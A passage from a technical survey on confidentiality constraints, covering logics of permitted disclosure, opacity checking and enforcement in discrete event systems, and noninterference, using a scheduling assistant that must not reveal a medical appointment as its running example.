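Suppose the sender announces only "I may not tell you that this person is an agent", or ¬P⁻p. This is true in world a, where the constraint forbids announcing p. It is also true in world b, where p is false and the sender may announce only truths. The announcement rules out neither world, so it reveals nothing.

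Refusing to answer the question amounts to saying "I may neither confirm nor deny it", or ¬P⁻p ∧ ¬P⁻¬p. In world b the sender may deny it, so the refusal is true only in world a. Announcing it leaves the recipient with {a}, which is not an ideal state, so the refusal is forbidden even without a norm about norms. If the secret is two-sided, N(a) and N(b) both contain only {a, b}, so the refusal is true in both worlds and safe to give. This is why the database censor of Biskup and Weibert also withholds some harmless answers.

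The derivation still misses one way to leak the secret. It permits the sender to say "no" in b and to say nothing in a, since it does not count silence as an announcement that changes the recipient's state. But an agent that follows this policy is silent only in a, so its silence reveals the secret to anyone who knows the policy. Besides checking each message, the agent therefore has to treat silence, like the scheduling assistant's "busy", as an announcement of the condition under which its policy produces it.

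### Duties that arise after a disclosure

A disclosure can also oblige the sender to say more. Li and colleagues consider a recipient who is entitled to some classified information p. The only constraint is that she must not be left knowing p without also knowing that it is classified (c). She has received p but does not yet know c.

Her current state contains two worlds, one where c is true and one where it is false. The constraint excludes exactly this state. The only ideal state within her current state contains just the actual world, where c is true, so O⁻c holds. The duty to announce c follows, although no rule mentions announcing it.

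The definition of obligation covers only states that the sender can still reach, and this example shows why. A state in which the recipient knew neither p nor c would also satisfy the constraint. If that state counted, the sender would have no duty to announce c. But the sender cannot reach it, because the recipient already knows p and no message will make her forget it.

The case is harder when the disclosure was itself a breach, as when a sender leaks a classified address (a). Two norms apply:

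> ¬PₛKᵣa and Kᵣa → OₛKᵣc

The sender should now tell her that the address is classified, but this obligation follows from neither logic. In the 2011 logic, a message is obligatory only if it restores compliance, and no message can do so while she knows the address. In the 2025 logic, no ideal state is reachable, so the condition for O⁻φ holds trivially for every true φ. Every true statement therefore becomes obligatory, including any other secrets the sender holds, yet no statement is even weakly permitted.

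One repair is to remove the violated prohibition before computing what to do next. Aucher and colleagues introduced an operator that removes a norm, to handle changes in the law. With only the second norm left, announcing c restores compliance and is obligatory. Removing the prohibition does no harm with this recipient, who already has the address, but the prohibition must stay in force for everyone else.

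### When the recipient has other sources

These derivations rest on strong assumptions. There is one sender and one recipient, and the recipient learns about the protected facts only from the sender, who never lies. The sender knows all the relevant facts and exactly what the recipient knows. Li and colleagues build in the last assumption by writing the model from the sender's point of view. Together, the assumptions make the recipient's knowledge much easier to track, because the sender can reconstruct it from a log of its own messages.

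In the website example, suppose that Bob has already obtained the list from a different server. The sender's log is empty, so in its model Bob considers seven worlds possible and the hash function is strongly permitted. Bob actually considers only three worlds possible, and the function leaves him with one, so he learns who visited what. The sender causes the violation even though it followed the derivation correctly. Anonymisation fails in practice in the same way. Sweeney showed in 2002 that people can identify individuals in anonymised data by combining it with other information, such as postal code and date of birth.

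Duties to inform fail in a different way. The spyware norm requires the sender to warn the recipient as soon as she knows the list of websites. If she learned it from someone else, the sender has no sign that the duty exists. A prohibition can also be violated without the sender doing anything, because it concerns what the recipient knows rather than what the sender contributed.

A sender who is unsure what the recipient knows can still be cautious. A message that doesn't reveal v to someone who knows more won't reveal it to someone who knows less. For a plain prohibition like this one, the sender can therefore assume that the recipient has everything she might have obtained elsewhere. For a duty to inform, the sender can safely assume only that she knows what the sender has told her. An agent with both kinds of constraint needs two models of the recipient, one that overestimates her knowledge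 and one that underestimates it. The drawback of this caution is that if the list might be in circulation, the server can never release the hash function, even to people who have not seen the list.

The same reasoning covers recipients who talk to one another. For a prohibition, the sender can treat them as a single recipient who has received all their messages. This does not work when the constraint concerns who knows what, as in the case Aucher and colleagues mention of someone who is permitted to know a budget but not to know who else knows it. Both papers leave multiple recipients and multiple senders to future work. With multiple senders, messages that are harmless separately can together leak information.

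Truthfulness matters because the update gives the recipient knowledge. If the sender may lie, a message gives the recipient only a belief, which may be false. Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian allowed a database to lie in this way in 1995 to protect its secrets. An honest sender who makes mistakes causes a similar problem. In both logics a permitted message has to be true, so an agent that isn't sure of a fact cannot establish that it is permitted to state that fact. If the agent states something false, the 2011 update leaves the recipient's knowledge unchanged, but a real recipient would probably believe the message.

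### The right to know

Some duties to inform arise only when somebody asks. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask a company whether it is processing her data and for what purpose. Her question creates the company's duty to tell her. The legal theorist Hohfeld would call her right to know a power, meaning an ability to change somebody else's duties.

In 2023 Li and Markovich published a logic of this power. Their model divides the possible worlds into cells. The recipient has the right to know whether φ if, within each cell, φ is either true in every world or false in every world. Her question changes the model only if she has this right. The update then removes every ideal epistemic state that would leave the question open, which gives the sender a duty to answer.

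*Reasoning with Epistemic Rights and Duties* (Lawniczak, Pasetto and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to automate this logic. It uses LogiKEy, a framework for experimenting with logics of legal and ethical reasoning, which translates a logic into higher-order logic so that existing theorem provers can handle it. The paper proves that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid, and encodes the translation in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. One of Isabelle's tools searches for a proof of a formula, and another for a counterexample.

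The test case has three facts and eight possible worlds. The facts are that a company processes a woman's data, that it does so to optimise the placement of advertisements, and that it uses proprietary software that relies on a mechanism X. She has the right to know whether the company processes her data and whether it does so for advertising. She has no right to know about the mechanism, because the regulation also protects trade secrets and software copyright.

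| What she has asked | What the company must tell her |
|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing |
| Whether it processes her data | that it does |
| Also whether the purpose is advertising | both facts |
| Whether it processes her data, and whether the software uses mechanism X | only that it processes her data |

The tools confirmed each row, proving 12 statements about rights and duties across the four situations and refuting another 12. The encoding makes the mechanism a two-sided secret, since every ideal state leaves open whether the software uses it. The company can therefore decline to answer without revealing anything.

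Lawniczak and colleagues entered the worlds, the rights and the prohibition by hand, so the tools checked what follows from one reading of the regulation. A lawyer would still have to judge whether trade secrecy covers the mechanism. The logic also has only one sender and one recipient. Within those limits, a developer could use the method to test an assistant's disclosure rules before deployment. A proof would confirm that a question creates the intended duty, and a counterexample would be a specific situation in which it doesn't.

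## Opacity and how to check it

Testing disclosure rules one situation at a time leaves most situations untested. The developer of a scheduling assistant may want to know whether any sequence of requests and replies, however long, lets a colleague find out about a medical appointment. Control theorists answer such questions by checking whether the system is opaque, meaning that the observer can never be certain a secret holds. For a system with finitely many states, their algorithms either confirm opacity for every possible run or produce a sequence of observations that reveals the secret.

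### States, observations and estimates

A discrete event system changes state only when an event occurs. Yin writes such a system as G = (X, Σ, δ, X₀), where X is the set of states and Σ is the set of events. The function δ gives the states that each event can lead to from each state, and X₀ is the set of states in which the system can start. If X and Σ are finite, G is a finite automaton.

In the simplest case, the observation map P deletes the events the observer cannot see and keeps the rest. The secret is a set of states, X_S. A designer may instead want to protect a sequence of events, such as cancelling one appointment and booking another. If a finite automaton can recognise the sequence, the designer can split the states so that each one records whether the sequence has occurred, and then mark the states where it has occurred as secret.

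The observer knows G and reasons from what she sees. Her state estimate after seeing α is the set of states the system could be in:

> X̂(α) = {x : some sequence of events s leads from a starting state to x, and P(s) = α}

The observer knows a fact about the current state when it is true in every state in her estimate. This is the earlier definition of K for an observer with perfect recall, since the estimate depends on everything she has seen. The secret is revealed when her whole estimate lies inside X_S.

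The scheduling example needs six states. In M₀, W₀ and F₀, the slot is medical, work or free, respectively, and the colleague has asked but has no answer yet. M₁, W₁ and F₁ are the same three cases after the reply. The events are the replies, and the colleague sees all of them. X_S is {M₀, M₁}.

### Secrets in the present, past and future

An observer can also use what she sees today to work out where somebody was last week or will be next week. Someone who wants to hide a visit to a hospital gains little if others can work it out the next day. Researchers have therefore defined several variants of opacity, each with its own estimate:

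| Variant | What the observer must never be sure of | Estimate that must not lie inside the secret set |
|---|---|---|
| Current-state | the system is in a secret state now | possible current states |
| Initial-state | the system started in a secret state | possible starting states |
| K-step | the system was in a secret state at a particular moment, up to K observations ago | possible states at that moment |
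| Infinite-step | the same, for any past moment | possible states at that moment |
| Pre-opacity | the system will be in a secret state at a particular moment, K or more events from now | possible states at that moment |

Current-state opacity is K-step opacity with K = 0, and infinite-step opacity is what remains when K has no limit.

Yang and Yin (2020), in *Secure Your Intention*, introduced pre-opacity for agents that want to hide what they are about to do. In their example, a robot intends to attack a location. On the shortest route, its first visible move reveals the target two moves before it arrives. A longer route looks the same as a harmless journey until the last move, so the defenders get no warning. They also define a stronger version, in which the observer must not be able to predict that the system will enter a secret state, even if she can't predict when.

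The same distinction matters for the past. Suppose the colleague works out that the user had a medical appointment on either Thursday or Friday but cannot tell which. Infinite-step opacity still holds, because for each day she cannot rule out that the user had no appointment then, yet she knows there was one. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Strong current-state and initial-state opacity of discrete-event systems*, point out this gap and close it by adding the stronger requirement that every run ending in a secret state must look the same as some run that never enters one. To check this, they delete the secret states from the automaton and test whether the remainder can still produce everything the observer might see when the full system reaches a secret state.

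*A General Language-Based Framework for Specifying and Verifying Notions of Opacity* (2021) calls opacity at each moment "separate" and opacity over the whole period "joint". A patient would usually want joint opacity.

### Running the check

To check current-state opacity, a program builds every estimate the observer could have. It begins with the starting states and any others that the system can reach unseen. For each possible next observation, it collects the states the system could then be in, and repeats this until no new sets appear. The process ends because n states have only 2ⁿ subsets. The system is current-state opaque if no estimate lies wholly inside X_S.

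Under policy A, the first estimate is {M₀, W₀, F₀}. Observing "busy" leads to {M₁, W₁}, and observing "free" leads to {F₁}. Each set contains a state outside X_S, so the system is opaque. Under policy B, "busy" leads to {M₁}, whose only state is in X_S, so the program returns "busy" as the observation that reveals the secret.

For a single reply, this method only reproduces the result from dynamic epistemic logic, but it becomes more useful when behaviour repeats. If a visible "new week" event returned the system to its three starting states, there would be infinitely many runs, but the program would stop once it found no new estimates beyond the same few.

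Now suppose that the assistant follows policy A and, after a medical appointment, on Friday posts a doctor's certificate to an absence list the colleague can read. The event "certificate" leads from M₁ to a new state E, in which Thursday is over. The event "no certificate" leads from W₁ and F₁ to E. E is not secret, because the user no longer has an appointment to hide.

| What the colleague has seen | Possible states now | Possible states just after the reply |
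|---|---|---|
| "busy" | M₁, W₁ | M₁, W₁ |
| "busy", then a certificate | E | M₁ |
| "busy", then no certificate | E | W₁ |
| "free", then no certificate | E | F₁ |

Current-state opacity still holds, since no set in the middle column lies inside X_S. Infinite-step and one-step opacity fail, because the colleague learns from the certificate that the slot was medical. Initial-state opacity also fails, because only M₀ can lead to a certificate.

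A designer could also have caught this leak by defining the secret as "the user has had a medical appointment". That would split E into a secret and a non-secret version, and the current-state check would then find an estimate containing only the secret version. The result therefore depends on both the variant of opacity and how the designer defines the states.

### Estimating the past

A program needs a further construction to compute the last column. *Transforming opacity verification to nonblocking verification in modular systems* (Mohajerani and Lafortune, 2019) describes the usual one, a data structure called the two-way observer. One half computes the ordinary estimate from the observations up to the moment in question. The other half starts from all states and traces the later observations backwards to find the states that could have led to them. The system must have been in a state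 that belongs to both sets.

In the example, "busy" gives the set {M₁, W₁}. Working back from the certificate gives {M₁}, because a certificate can only follow M₁. The two sets share only M₁, so the colleague knows that the slot was medical.

The two-way observer may have to store every combination of two sets of states, about a trillion combinations for 20 states. Balun and Masopust (2021) found a more efficient method in *K-Step Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*. Whenever an estimate contains a secret state, their algorithm pairs that state with the set of non-secret alternatives and follows both forward. After "busy", the pair is (M₁, {W₁}). A certificate takes M₁ to E and is impossible from W₁, so the pair becomes (E, ∅). K-step opacity fails exactly when the set of alternatives becomes empty within K observations.

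An automaton with 20 states has at most about 21 million such pairs. The bound on the running time does not depend on K, which matters because K can be very large. An automaton with n states is infinite-step opaque exactly when it is (2ⁿ − 2)-step opaque, so for 20 states infinite-step opacity means looking back over about a million observations.

The choice of algorithm makes an even larger difference for the joint version. *Reduced-Complexity Verification for K-Step and Infinite-Step Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2023) lists one earlier method whose complexity grows as 2 to the power (K + 2)n and another that needs K·2ⁿ states. For a 20-state system and K = 3, the first figure is 2¹⁰⁰ and the second is about three million.

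### When the observer has to find out

Engineers who monitor machines want the opposite of opacity. A system is diagnosable if, whenever a fault occurs, the observer can be certain of it within a limited time. Yin sums up diagnosability as "always eventually know" and infinite-step opacity as "always not know". Diagnosability is therefore a natural way to state a duty to inform by a deadline.

Suppose the payroll office must learn of every medical absence within a day. If payroll reads the absence list, the certificate makes medical appointments diagnosable for payroll, but it also violates infinite-step opacity for the colleague. The assistant can satisfy both constraints only if the two observers have different observation maps, for example because it sends the certificate only to payroll.

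Diagnosability is much easier to check than opacity. A violation of diagnosability consists of two runs that look alike indefinitely, one with the fault and one without, so a program only has to search through pairs of states. A system with 20 states has 400 pairs. A violation of opacity is a secret run that looks different from every non-secret run, so the program has to keep track of all the non-secret runs at once, which requires sets of states.

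*Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (Masopust and Yin, 2017) reports that diagnosability of a single system can be checked in polynomial time. The paper also discusses a weaker requirement, under which the observer has no fixed deadline for detecting the fault but must always have some chance of doing so. Checking this weaker requirement is PSPACE-complete, as is checking opacity.

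### What checking costs

An automaton with 20 states has 2²⁰ subsets, about a million, and each extra state doubles the number. Checking opacity is PSPACE-complete, which leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid exponential time or at least greatly reduce it.

Balun and Osička (2023), in *Speed Me up if You Can*, addressed this question using the strong exponential time hypothesis. It implies that no algorithm for deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is substantially faster, in the worst case, than trying all 2ᴺ assignments of true and false to its N variables. They convert a formula with N variables into an automaton with 2N + 2 states. A particular sequence of observations makes the estimate run through all the assignments, like a binary counter. If one makes the formula true, a non-secret state enters the estimate and stays there; otherwise, the last observation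 can leave only the secret state in the estimate. The automaton is therefore opaque exactly when the formula can be made true.

The automaton has about twice as many states as the formula has variables, so an opacity checker substantially faster than 2^(n/2), or about 1.414ⁿ, would refute the hypothesis. The bound covers all the variants in the table above except pre-opacity, which Yang and Yin separately showed to be PSPACE-hard. A weaker hypothesis is enough to rule out subexponential algorithms, even if the observer can see only two kinds of event.

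Balun and Osička's conclusion that nobody can improve the current algorithms significantly holds only for the exponential growth in steps. Their result still permits an algorithm that takes 1.5ⁿ steps for n states. For 100 states, that is about three trillion times fewer steps than 2ⁿ.

Opacity is harder to check in real systems because they usually consist of several parts. If each of the 16 slots in a *CalBench* calendar could be medical, work or free, a single calendar would have about 43 million states, and five calendars together would have more than 10³⁸. Masopust and Yin proved that checking opacity is EXPSPACE-complete for systems described as a set of interacting modules. Any algorithm therefore needs an exponential amount of memory in some cases, so none can run in polynomial time, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

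The problem's complexity drops back to PSPACE if the observer sees every event that the modules share. A program can then keep a separate estimate of each module's state. With five modules of ten states each, it has to record 50 yes-or-no entries instead of 100,000, one for each combined state. However, an observer who reads all the messages between assistants also learns more, which may make opacity fail.

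Typical cases can be far easier than the worst ones. In the certificate example, the seven states have 128 subsets, but the program finds only four estimates. Mohajerani and Lafortune checked current-state opacity for a system of 4,000 automata in under a minute on a laptop. They simplified each automaton before combining it with others, by merging states whose differences don't matter for the check. The system was a small example scaled up, so its regular structure probably helped. For K-step opacity, their method can confirm that a system is opaque, but a negative result doesn't prove that there is a leak. According to Yin, the field still lacks standard benchmarks, and without them it is hard to say how often the worst case arises in practice.

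Opacity is undecidable for some richer models, meaning that no algorithm can check it in every case. These include general Petri nets, which represent concurrent processes and can have infinitely many states, and general timed automata, in which events depend on clocks. Timing matters for an assistant because a reply that takes longer when the slot is medical reveals the secret even if the wording is the same. Restrictions such as discrete time or a bounded time horizon can make opacity decidable for timed automata.

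### Hiding what somebody knows

An earlier constraint required that a teammate not know that the colleague knows whether the slot is free. *You Don't Know What I Know* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2022) turns such constraints into a property of discrete event systems called high-order opacity. A user wants to learn something about the system, and an observer with a different observation map must not find out that she has succeeded. The user succeeds when her estimate no longer contains any two states that she needs to tell apart.

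> For every run after which the user has succeeded, some run looks the same to the observer and leaves the user without success.

In their example, a central station can reach a robot only in certain regions, and it transmits only when it is sure that the robot is in one. An eavesdropper can intercept the message if he knows that the station is sure. If the robot crosses a bridge straight into a region with reception, both the station and the eavesdropper detect the crossing, so the eavesdropper knows that a message is coming. If the robot takes a longer route instead, the station is sure by the end of it, but what the eavesdropper has seen also fits another route that would leave the station unsure, so he can't tell whether the station is sure.

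High-order opacity allows the observer to know the underlying fact, but not to know that the user knows it. In the scheduling example, where the colleague is the user and the teammate is the observer, the semi-private reply violates high-order opacity for the same reason as before.

The direct way to check high-order opacity is to compute the observer's estimate of the user's estimate, which can produce up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets for n states. Cui and colleagues found that tracking which pairs of states the user might be unable to tell apart is enough, and this produces at most 2 to the power n² sets. For five states, that reduces the maximum from about four billion to 34 million. Checking high-order opacity is PSPACE-complete, as is checking ordinary opacity. It is decidable, unlike epistemic planning, where messages could keep enlarging the model, because the automaton is fixed and the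 constraint has only two levels of knowledge.

*On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to other combinations of who knows what. One of them, epistemic diagnosability, allows a secret to leak as long as the system's user always knows when it has. This would suit an assistant that has duties after a disclosure, such as telling the recipient that an address is classified, because it can fulfil them only if it knows the disclosure has happened. In the earlier example, where Bob had already obtained the website list from another server, the sender did not know that a disclosure had happened.

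### One hidden path or all of them

Ordinary opacity requires every secret run to look the same to an observer as some non-secret run. *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations* (Huang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a weaker property, existential opacity, which requires this of at least one secret run.

The example has four regions. The observer cannot distinguish region 1 from region 3, or region 2 from region 4, and region 2 is secret. A robot that starts in region 1 and goes through region 2 to region 4 produces a sequence of observations that no other path does, so the system is not opaque. But if the robot waits one step in region 1 before entering region 2, the observer sees the same sequence as if the robot had gone through region 3 to region 4, so the system is existentially opaque.

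To check the current-state version, a program builds a graph whose nodes pair the robot's actual state with the observer's estimate. It deletes the nodes where the estimate contains only secret states, then searches the remaining graph for a path to a secret state.

When planning, a designer can use existential opacity to check whether the agent has any way to carry out the secret behavior unnoticed. Existential opacity doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose that way, so a constraint on what others may learn still needs ordinary opacity.

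The definition also allows the innocent path to be any path the system could take, even one the agent would never take. If the robot always waits and then enters region 2, an observer who knows this habit will not believe that it went through region 3.

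## Making a system opaque

Yin distinguishes two ways to fix a leak found by a check. The designer can restrict what the system does so that no remaining run reveals the secret, or change the observation map so that the observer sees less or something different.

### Removing replies

The standard method for restricting behaviour is supervisory control, which Ramadge and Wonham introduced in 1987. The designer divides events into controllable ones, which a program called the supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. After each observation, the supervisor chooses which controllable events to disable next. It cannot make an event happen.

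A supervisor can control an assistant's replies but not a colleague's questions. It can only remove replies, so the model has to begin with every reply the assistant might give. Suppose the assistant can answer "busy" for any taken slot, or "busy, but I can move it" if the slot holds a work meeting. Policies A and B are then two supervisors of the same system. Policy A disables the offer to move the meeting, and policy B disables the plain "busy" for work meetings.

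| Supervisor | Replies left for a work meeting | Estimate after "busy" if the colleague doesn't know the supervisor | Estimate after "busy" if she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | both | M₁, W₁ | M₁, W₁ |
| Policy B | the offer | M₁, W₁ | M₁ |
| Policy A | "busy" | M₁, W₁ | M₁, W₁ |

A colleague who doesn't know what the supervisor allows must consider everything the uncontrolled system could do. That includes answering "busy" about a work meeting, which gives the medical appointment a cover story even though policy B would never produce it. If she knows what the supervisor allows, the cover story must come from behaviour it permits. Policy B permits no such behaviour, so she can infer the medical appointment. Switching to policy A restores the cover story.

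The repair works because it allows a reply that policy B had disabled. Disabling an event can remove the cover story for some other run, so what the observer can infer depends on which supervisor the designer chooses. The designer therefore cannot work out the observer's inferences first and choose the supervisor afterwards. Some methods alternate between the two steps, removing leaks and then recomputing what the observer can infer from the remaining runs. According to Cui and colleagues, these methods are not guaranteed to reach an answer.

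A supervisor that disables every reply also keeps the secret, but it makes the assistant useless. *Supervisory Control for Opacity* (Dubreil, Darondeau and Marchand, 2010) therefore looks for the most permissive controller, which disables as little as possible. In the scheduling example, that controller disables nothing, because "busy" has two explanations as long as both replies are possible for a work meeting. But opacity can fail when an agent uses only some of the behaviour it is allowed. A developer who takes this result as permission to choose either reply, and then always makes the offer, has built policy B again.

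### Solved and unsolved cases

Researchers have solved the problem for every finite system when the observer doesn't know the supervisor. A program computes the observer's estimates from the uncontrolled system, so they don't depend on which supervisor the designer picks. The supervisor only has to keep the system from producing estimates that reveal the secret.

If she does know it, the difficulty depends on which events each party sees. *Opacity Enforcing Control Synthesis* proves that an optimal controller always exists if the controller can observe every event it can disable. Existing algorithms for finding it generally require that the controller and the observer see the same events, or that one of them sees everything the other sees. *Supervisory Control for Opacity and other analysis problematics* (Marchand, Darondeau and colleagues, 2013) makes explicit that these algorithms also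 can't help when the uncontrollable events reveal the secret by themselves.

The scheduling example is one of the solved cases, because the assistant sees the calendar as well as every reply the colleague sees. If the colleague also sees the user leave the building and the assistant doesn't, their observations are incomparable, meaning each sees something the other misses. Nobody has found a general algorithm for this case or proved that none exists, and Yin notes that the question has been open for nearly two decades. Incomparable observations are probably the usual situation for a real assistant, because its users and their colleagues meet outside the chat window.

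In 2026 Cui and colleagues solved the intermediate case, in which the observer overhears the supervisor's decisions, without restricting what either of them can see. The supervisor can't be sure what the observer has seen, so it keeps a list of possibilities, each combining a state of the system with an estimate she might have. Choosing decisions then becomes a game in which the supervisor must never let her reach a revealing estimate.

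In the example, the observer sees an event and then overhears three decisions. Each decision means that the supervisor has seen an event, so the observer knows that at least three hidden events have occurred and that the system is in either state 6 or the secret state 7. The second decision disabled the only event that leads to state 6, so she can conclude that the system is in state 7. As with policy B, the supervisor can prevent the leak by allowing more, in this case by enabling that event in its second decision.

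The problem is also easier if the designer makes all the choices before the system runs. *Verification and Enforcement of Strong State-Based Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* (Han, Zhang and Li, 2024) gives algorithms that do this by removing individual transitions, such as the offer in state W₀. The algorithms need no assumption about which events the supervisor can see, and they have the same worst-case complexity as checking for opacity.

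*Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) covers a wider class of requirements. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs. Opacity is one, since whether a run leaks depends on which other runs exist. The paper proves that an algorithm can always decide whether a finite system can be made to meet such a requirement by removing transitions. One reason is that there are only finitely many sets of transitions to remove, so a program could in principle try them all. A supervisor that remembers the past may decide differently after each of infinitely many histories, so this result doesn't settle the older question.

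Their controller may also act on facts it cannot observe. In one of their examples, a trusted third party handles receipts for messages between two people. In one solution, the third party sends the receipts after a message that went directly from one person to the other, even though it never observed that message. To exclude such solutions, the designer has to require the controller to act the same way whenever it has observed the same things.

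### Choosing at random

For some systems, a randomised supervisor can keep the secret from an observer who knows the policy, but no deterministic supervisor can. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control using Non-deterministic Supervisors* (Xie, Yin and Li, 2020) gives an example in which the supervisor can enable either, both or neither of two hidden events, c₁ and c₂. The observer sees only the event that follows, which is o₁, o₂ or o₃.

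| First decision | What the observer can work out |
|---|---|
| Enable neither | the system is still in its starting state, which is secret |
| Enable c₁ only | o₁ means that the system is in secret state 4 |
| Enable c₂ only | o₂ means that the system is in secret state 4 |
| Enable both | o₃ becomes possible and means that the system is in secret state 4 |
| Enable c₁ or c₂, chosen by a coin toss | nothing certain |

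With the coin toss, o₃ can't occur because it requires both hidden events. After o₁, the system is in state 4 if the supervisor chose c₁ and in a harmless state if it chose c₂. The observer knows the supervisor tossed a coin but not how it landed.

Planning random choices takes a lot of computation. The supervisor sees the result of each toss but the observer doesn't, so the supervisor has to track which of its own estimates she considers possible. For a system with n states, there can be 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets to track, compared with 2ⁿ for a deterministic supervisor that sees what she sees.

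Randomising also prevents only certainty, so the colleague may still be able to guess well. Suppose the assistant offers to move nine out of ten work meetings and answers "busy" about the rest. She can never be sure that a slot is medical, so the system is opaque. But with the earlier probabilities, a slot has a 0.1 probability of being medical and getting the answer "busy", and a 0.05 probability of being a work meeting and getting that answer. If she hears "busy" and guesses "medical", she will be right two times in three, compared with one time in six under policy A.

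### Changing what the observer sees

Restricting behaviour fails when the revealing event is uncontrollable. In the certificate example, if the personnel department posts certificates to the absence list automatically, nothing the assistant replies can prevent the leak, so somebody has to change what the colleague can read.

One way is to collect less. Sensors often transmit their readings over channels that an outsider can overhear, so a system may switch some sensors off at certain times. Cassez, Dubreil and Marchand (2012), in *Synthesis of opaque systems with static and dynamic masks*, study static masks, which fix the set of visible events, and dynamic masks, which change it as the system runs. In an example from the slides of Marchand and colleagues, a static mask has to hide one of two event types, a or b, permanently. A dynamic mask hides b only between the first a and the second,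 and shows everything else.

The closest equivalent for an assistant is to look up only whether a slot is taken. The assistant can't reveal why, because it never finds out, but it also can't offer to move work meetings.

In the information release problem, the system sees everything and aims to publish as much as possible while staying opaque. Leaving only the certificates out of the absence list is not enough. Every other entry reads "no certificate", so once Friday has passed, a missing entry reveals the appointment. After a "busy" reply, the system must therefore withhold the entry whether or not there is a certificate. After "free", it can still publish "no certificate", which tells the colleague nothing new.

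Yin considers information release harder than sensor activation. A system that switches off its own sensors receives the same observations as the eavesdropper, whereas one that publishes selectively has more information than she does and must determine what she infers from the omissions.

### Withholding and fabricating

A system can also publish events that never happened. An insertion function is a program placed between the system and the observer. As *Synthesis of Insertion Functions to Enforce Decentralized and Joint Opacity Properties* (2018) defines it, the function takes the events so far, s, and the next event, e, and outputs

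> f(s, e) = s′e

where s′ is a string of fictitious events that the observer can't tell from real ones. The string may be empty. Edit functions can replace real events as well.

In a small example from *Parameter and Insertion Function Co-synthesis for Opacity Enhancement* (2018), the event b occurs, the function inserts an a before it, and the observer sees ab and concludes that the system is in state 2. The method assumes that she knows nothing about how the function works. If she does know, she will allow for insertions and may still learn the secret. It takes more computation to design a function that works even then. *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (2019) describes earlier work that models this problem as a three-player game.

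State estimates provide a test for deception. The observer calculates her estimate from what she believes about the system. An edit function deceives her if it can make that estimate exclude the actual state, because she is then certain of something false. Inserting *a* does this. A publicly known edit function doesn't deceive her, because she accounts for the edits and her estimate still includes the actual state. A hidden supervisor doesn't either, because every run it allows is also a run of the uncontrolled system. An observer who reasons from the uncontrolled system therefore always includes the actual state in her estimate.

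Withholding information can also fail the test. If the colleague believes the absence list is complete, and a missing entry usually means that there was no certificate, removing a certificate makes her certain that the slot wasn't medical. This misleads her even though the system has invented nothing. The designer can avoid this by telling readers that the list may have gaps.

An agent that writes sentences can pass the test and still be dishonest. Suppose an edit function replaces the plain "busy" for medical appointments with "busy, but I can move it", and everyone knows this. The colleague's estimate after the offer is {M₁, W₁}, which includes the truth. But the assistant has made an offer it doesn't intend to keep, and she may rely on it when making plans. The opposite edit, which replaces the offer with "busy", gives her a true but less informative reply. It makes policy B's replies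 the same as policy A's without changing the policy itself. This reply also satisfies the logics of permitted messages described earlier, which require a permitted message to be true.

When neither restriction nor editing is enough alone, a designer can combine them. *Privacy-Preserving Co-synthesis Against Sensor-Actuator Eavesdropping Intruder* (2021) designs a mask, an edit function and a supervisor together. It treats them as separate, cooperating controllers. Designing such controllers is undecidable in general, so its algorithm builds them one after another and may miss a combination that would work.

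### Monitoring what the recipient could infer

A monitor can also enforce opacity while the system runs. Before each message goes out, the monitor computes the estimate the recipient would have after reading it. If that estimate lies entirely inside the secret set, the monitor blocks or delays the message.

The monitor has to count silence as an observation, as with refusals. If the assistant follows policy B and the monitor blocks only "busy", the colleague gets no reply exactly when the slot is medical. The monitor therefore has to block the offers too, so that silence leaves both M₁ and W₁ possible.

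Delaying output helps only with secrets that expire. It can protect a courier's location that needs to stay hidden for an hour, but not a medical appointment that will still be private after the delay. *Enforcement and validation (at runtime) of various notions of opacity* describes an enforcer that can hold events back and release them later, within a maximum delay that the designer sets. For the simplest kind of opacity, a maximum delay of one step is enough. *Enforcing Opacity in Discrete Event Systems via Delayed Observations* (2026) defines a version of opacity for observers who receive events late, and shows that longer delays never make a system less opaque.

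The monitor also needs information about what the recipient sees, and some of that may not pass through the monitor. Marchand and colleagues consider a monitor whose observations differ from the attacker's. At any moment, the monitor's observations may establish that the attacker has the secret, that she will get it, or that she doesn't have it, or they may be inconclusive. The monitor can detect every leak if and only if the leaks are diagnosable from its observations. Blocking requires detecting every leak before it happens, which is possible only if the leaks are predictable from those observations.

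Above all, the monitor needs a model of the system. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) explains that designers usually build such monitors by analysing a model before the system runs. Bollig distinguishes between white-box systems, which have an accurate model, gray-box systems, whose model leaves things out, and black-box systems, which have no reliable model. An assistant built on a language model is close to a black box, because nobody has a list of what it would have replied if the calendar had been different.

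The monitor becomes too lenient if the model includes every reply the assistant could conceivably give in each state. It would accept "busy" from an assistant that follows policy B, because the model contains work meetings with the same reply, although the real assistant never gives that reply for work meetings. Label-based enforcement doesn't need a model of the assistant's replies, because it restricts where data may flow regardless of what a recipient could infer from it.

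## Noninterference and its relation to knowledge and opacity

To check opacity, a program has to work out what an observer could infer. Noninterference instead compares what the observer sees when the secret changes and everything else stays the same. If there is never a difference, the observer learns nothing about the secret from the system, however well she reasons.

### Deleting the secret actions

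Goguen and Meseguer published the definition in 1982, and it became a standard way to define security for computers whose users have different clearances. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it for a machine that starts in state s₀ and carries out its users' actions one at a time. Each action a comes from a domain, dom(a), such as a group of users with the same clearance. A relation lists which domains may influence which others. For an observer in domain v, purge(α, v) is the sequence of actions α without the actions of any domain that may not influence v. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every further action a,

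> output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

Here run(s₀, α) is the state the machine reaches after α, and output is the result it returns for *a*. So whoever submits *a* gets the same result as if the forbidden actions had never happened.

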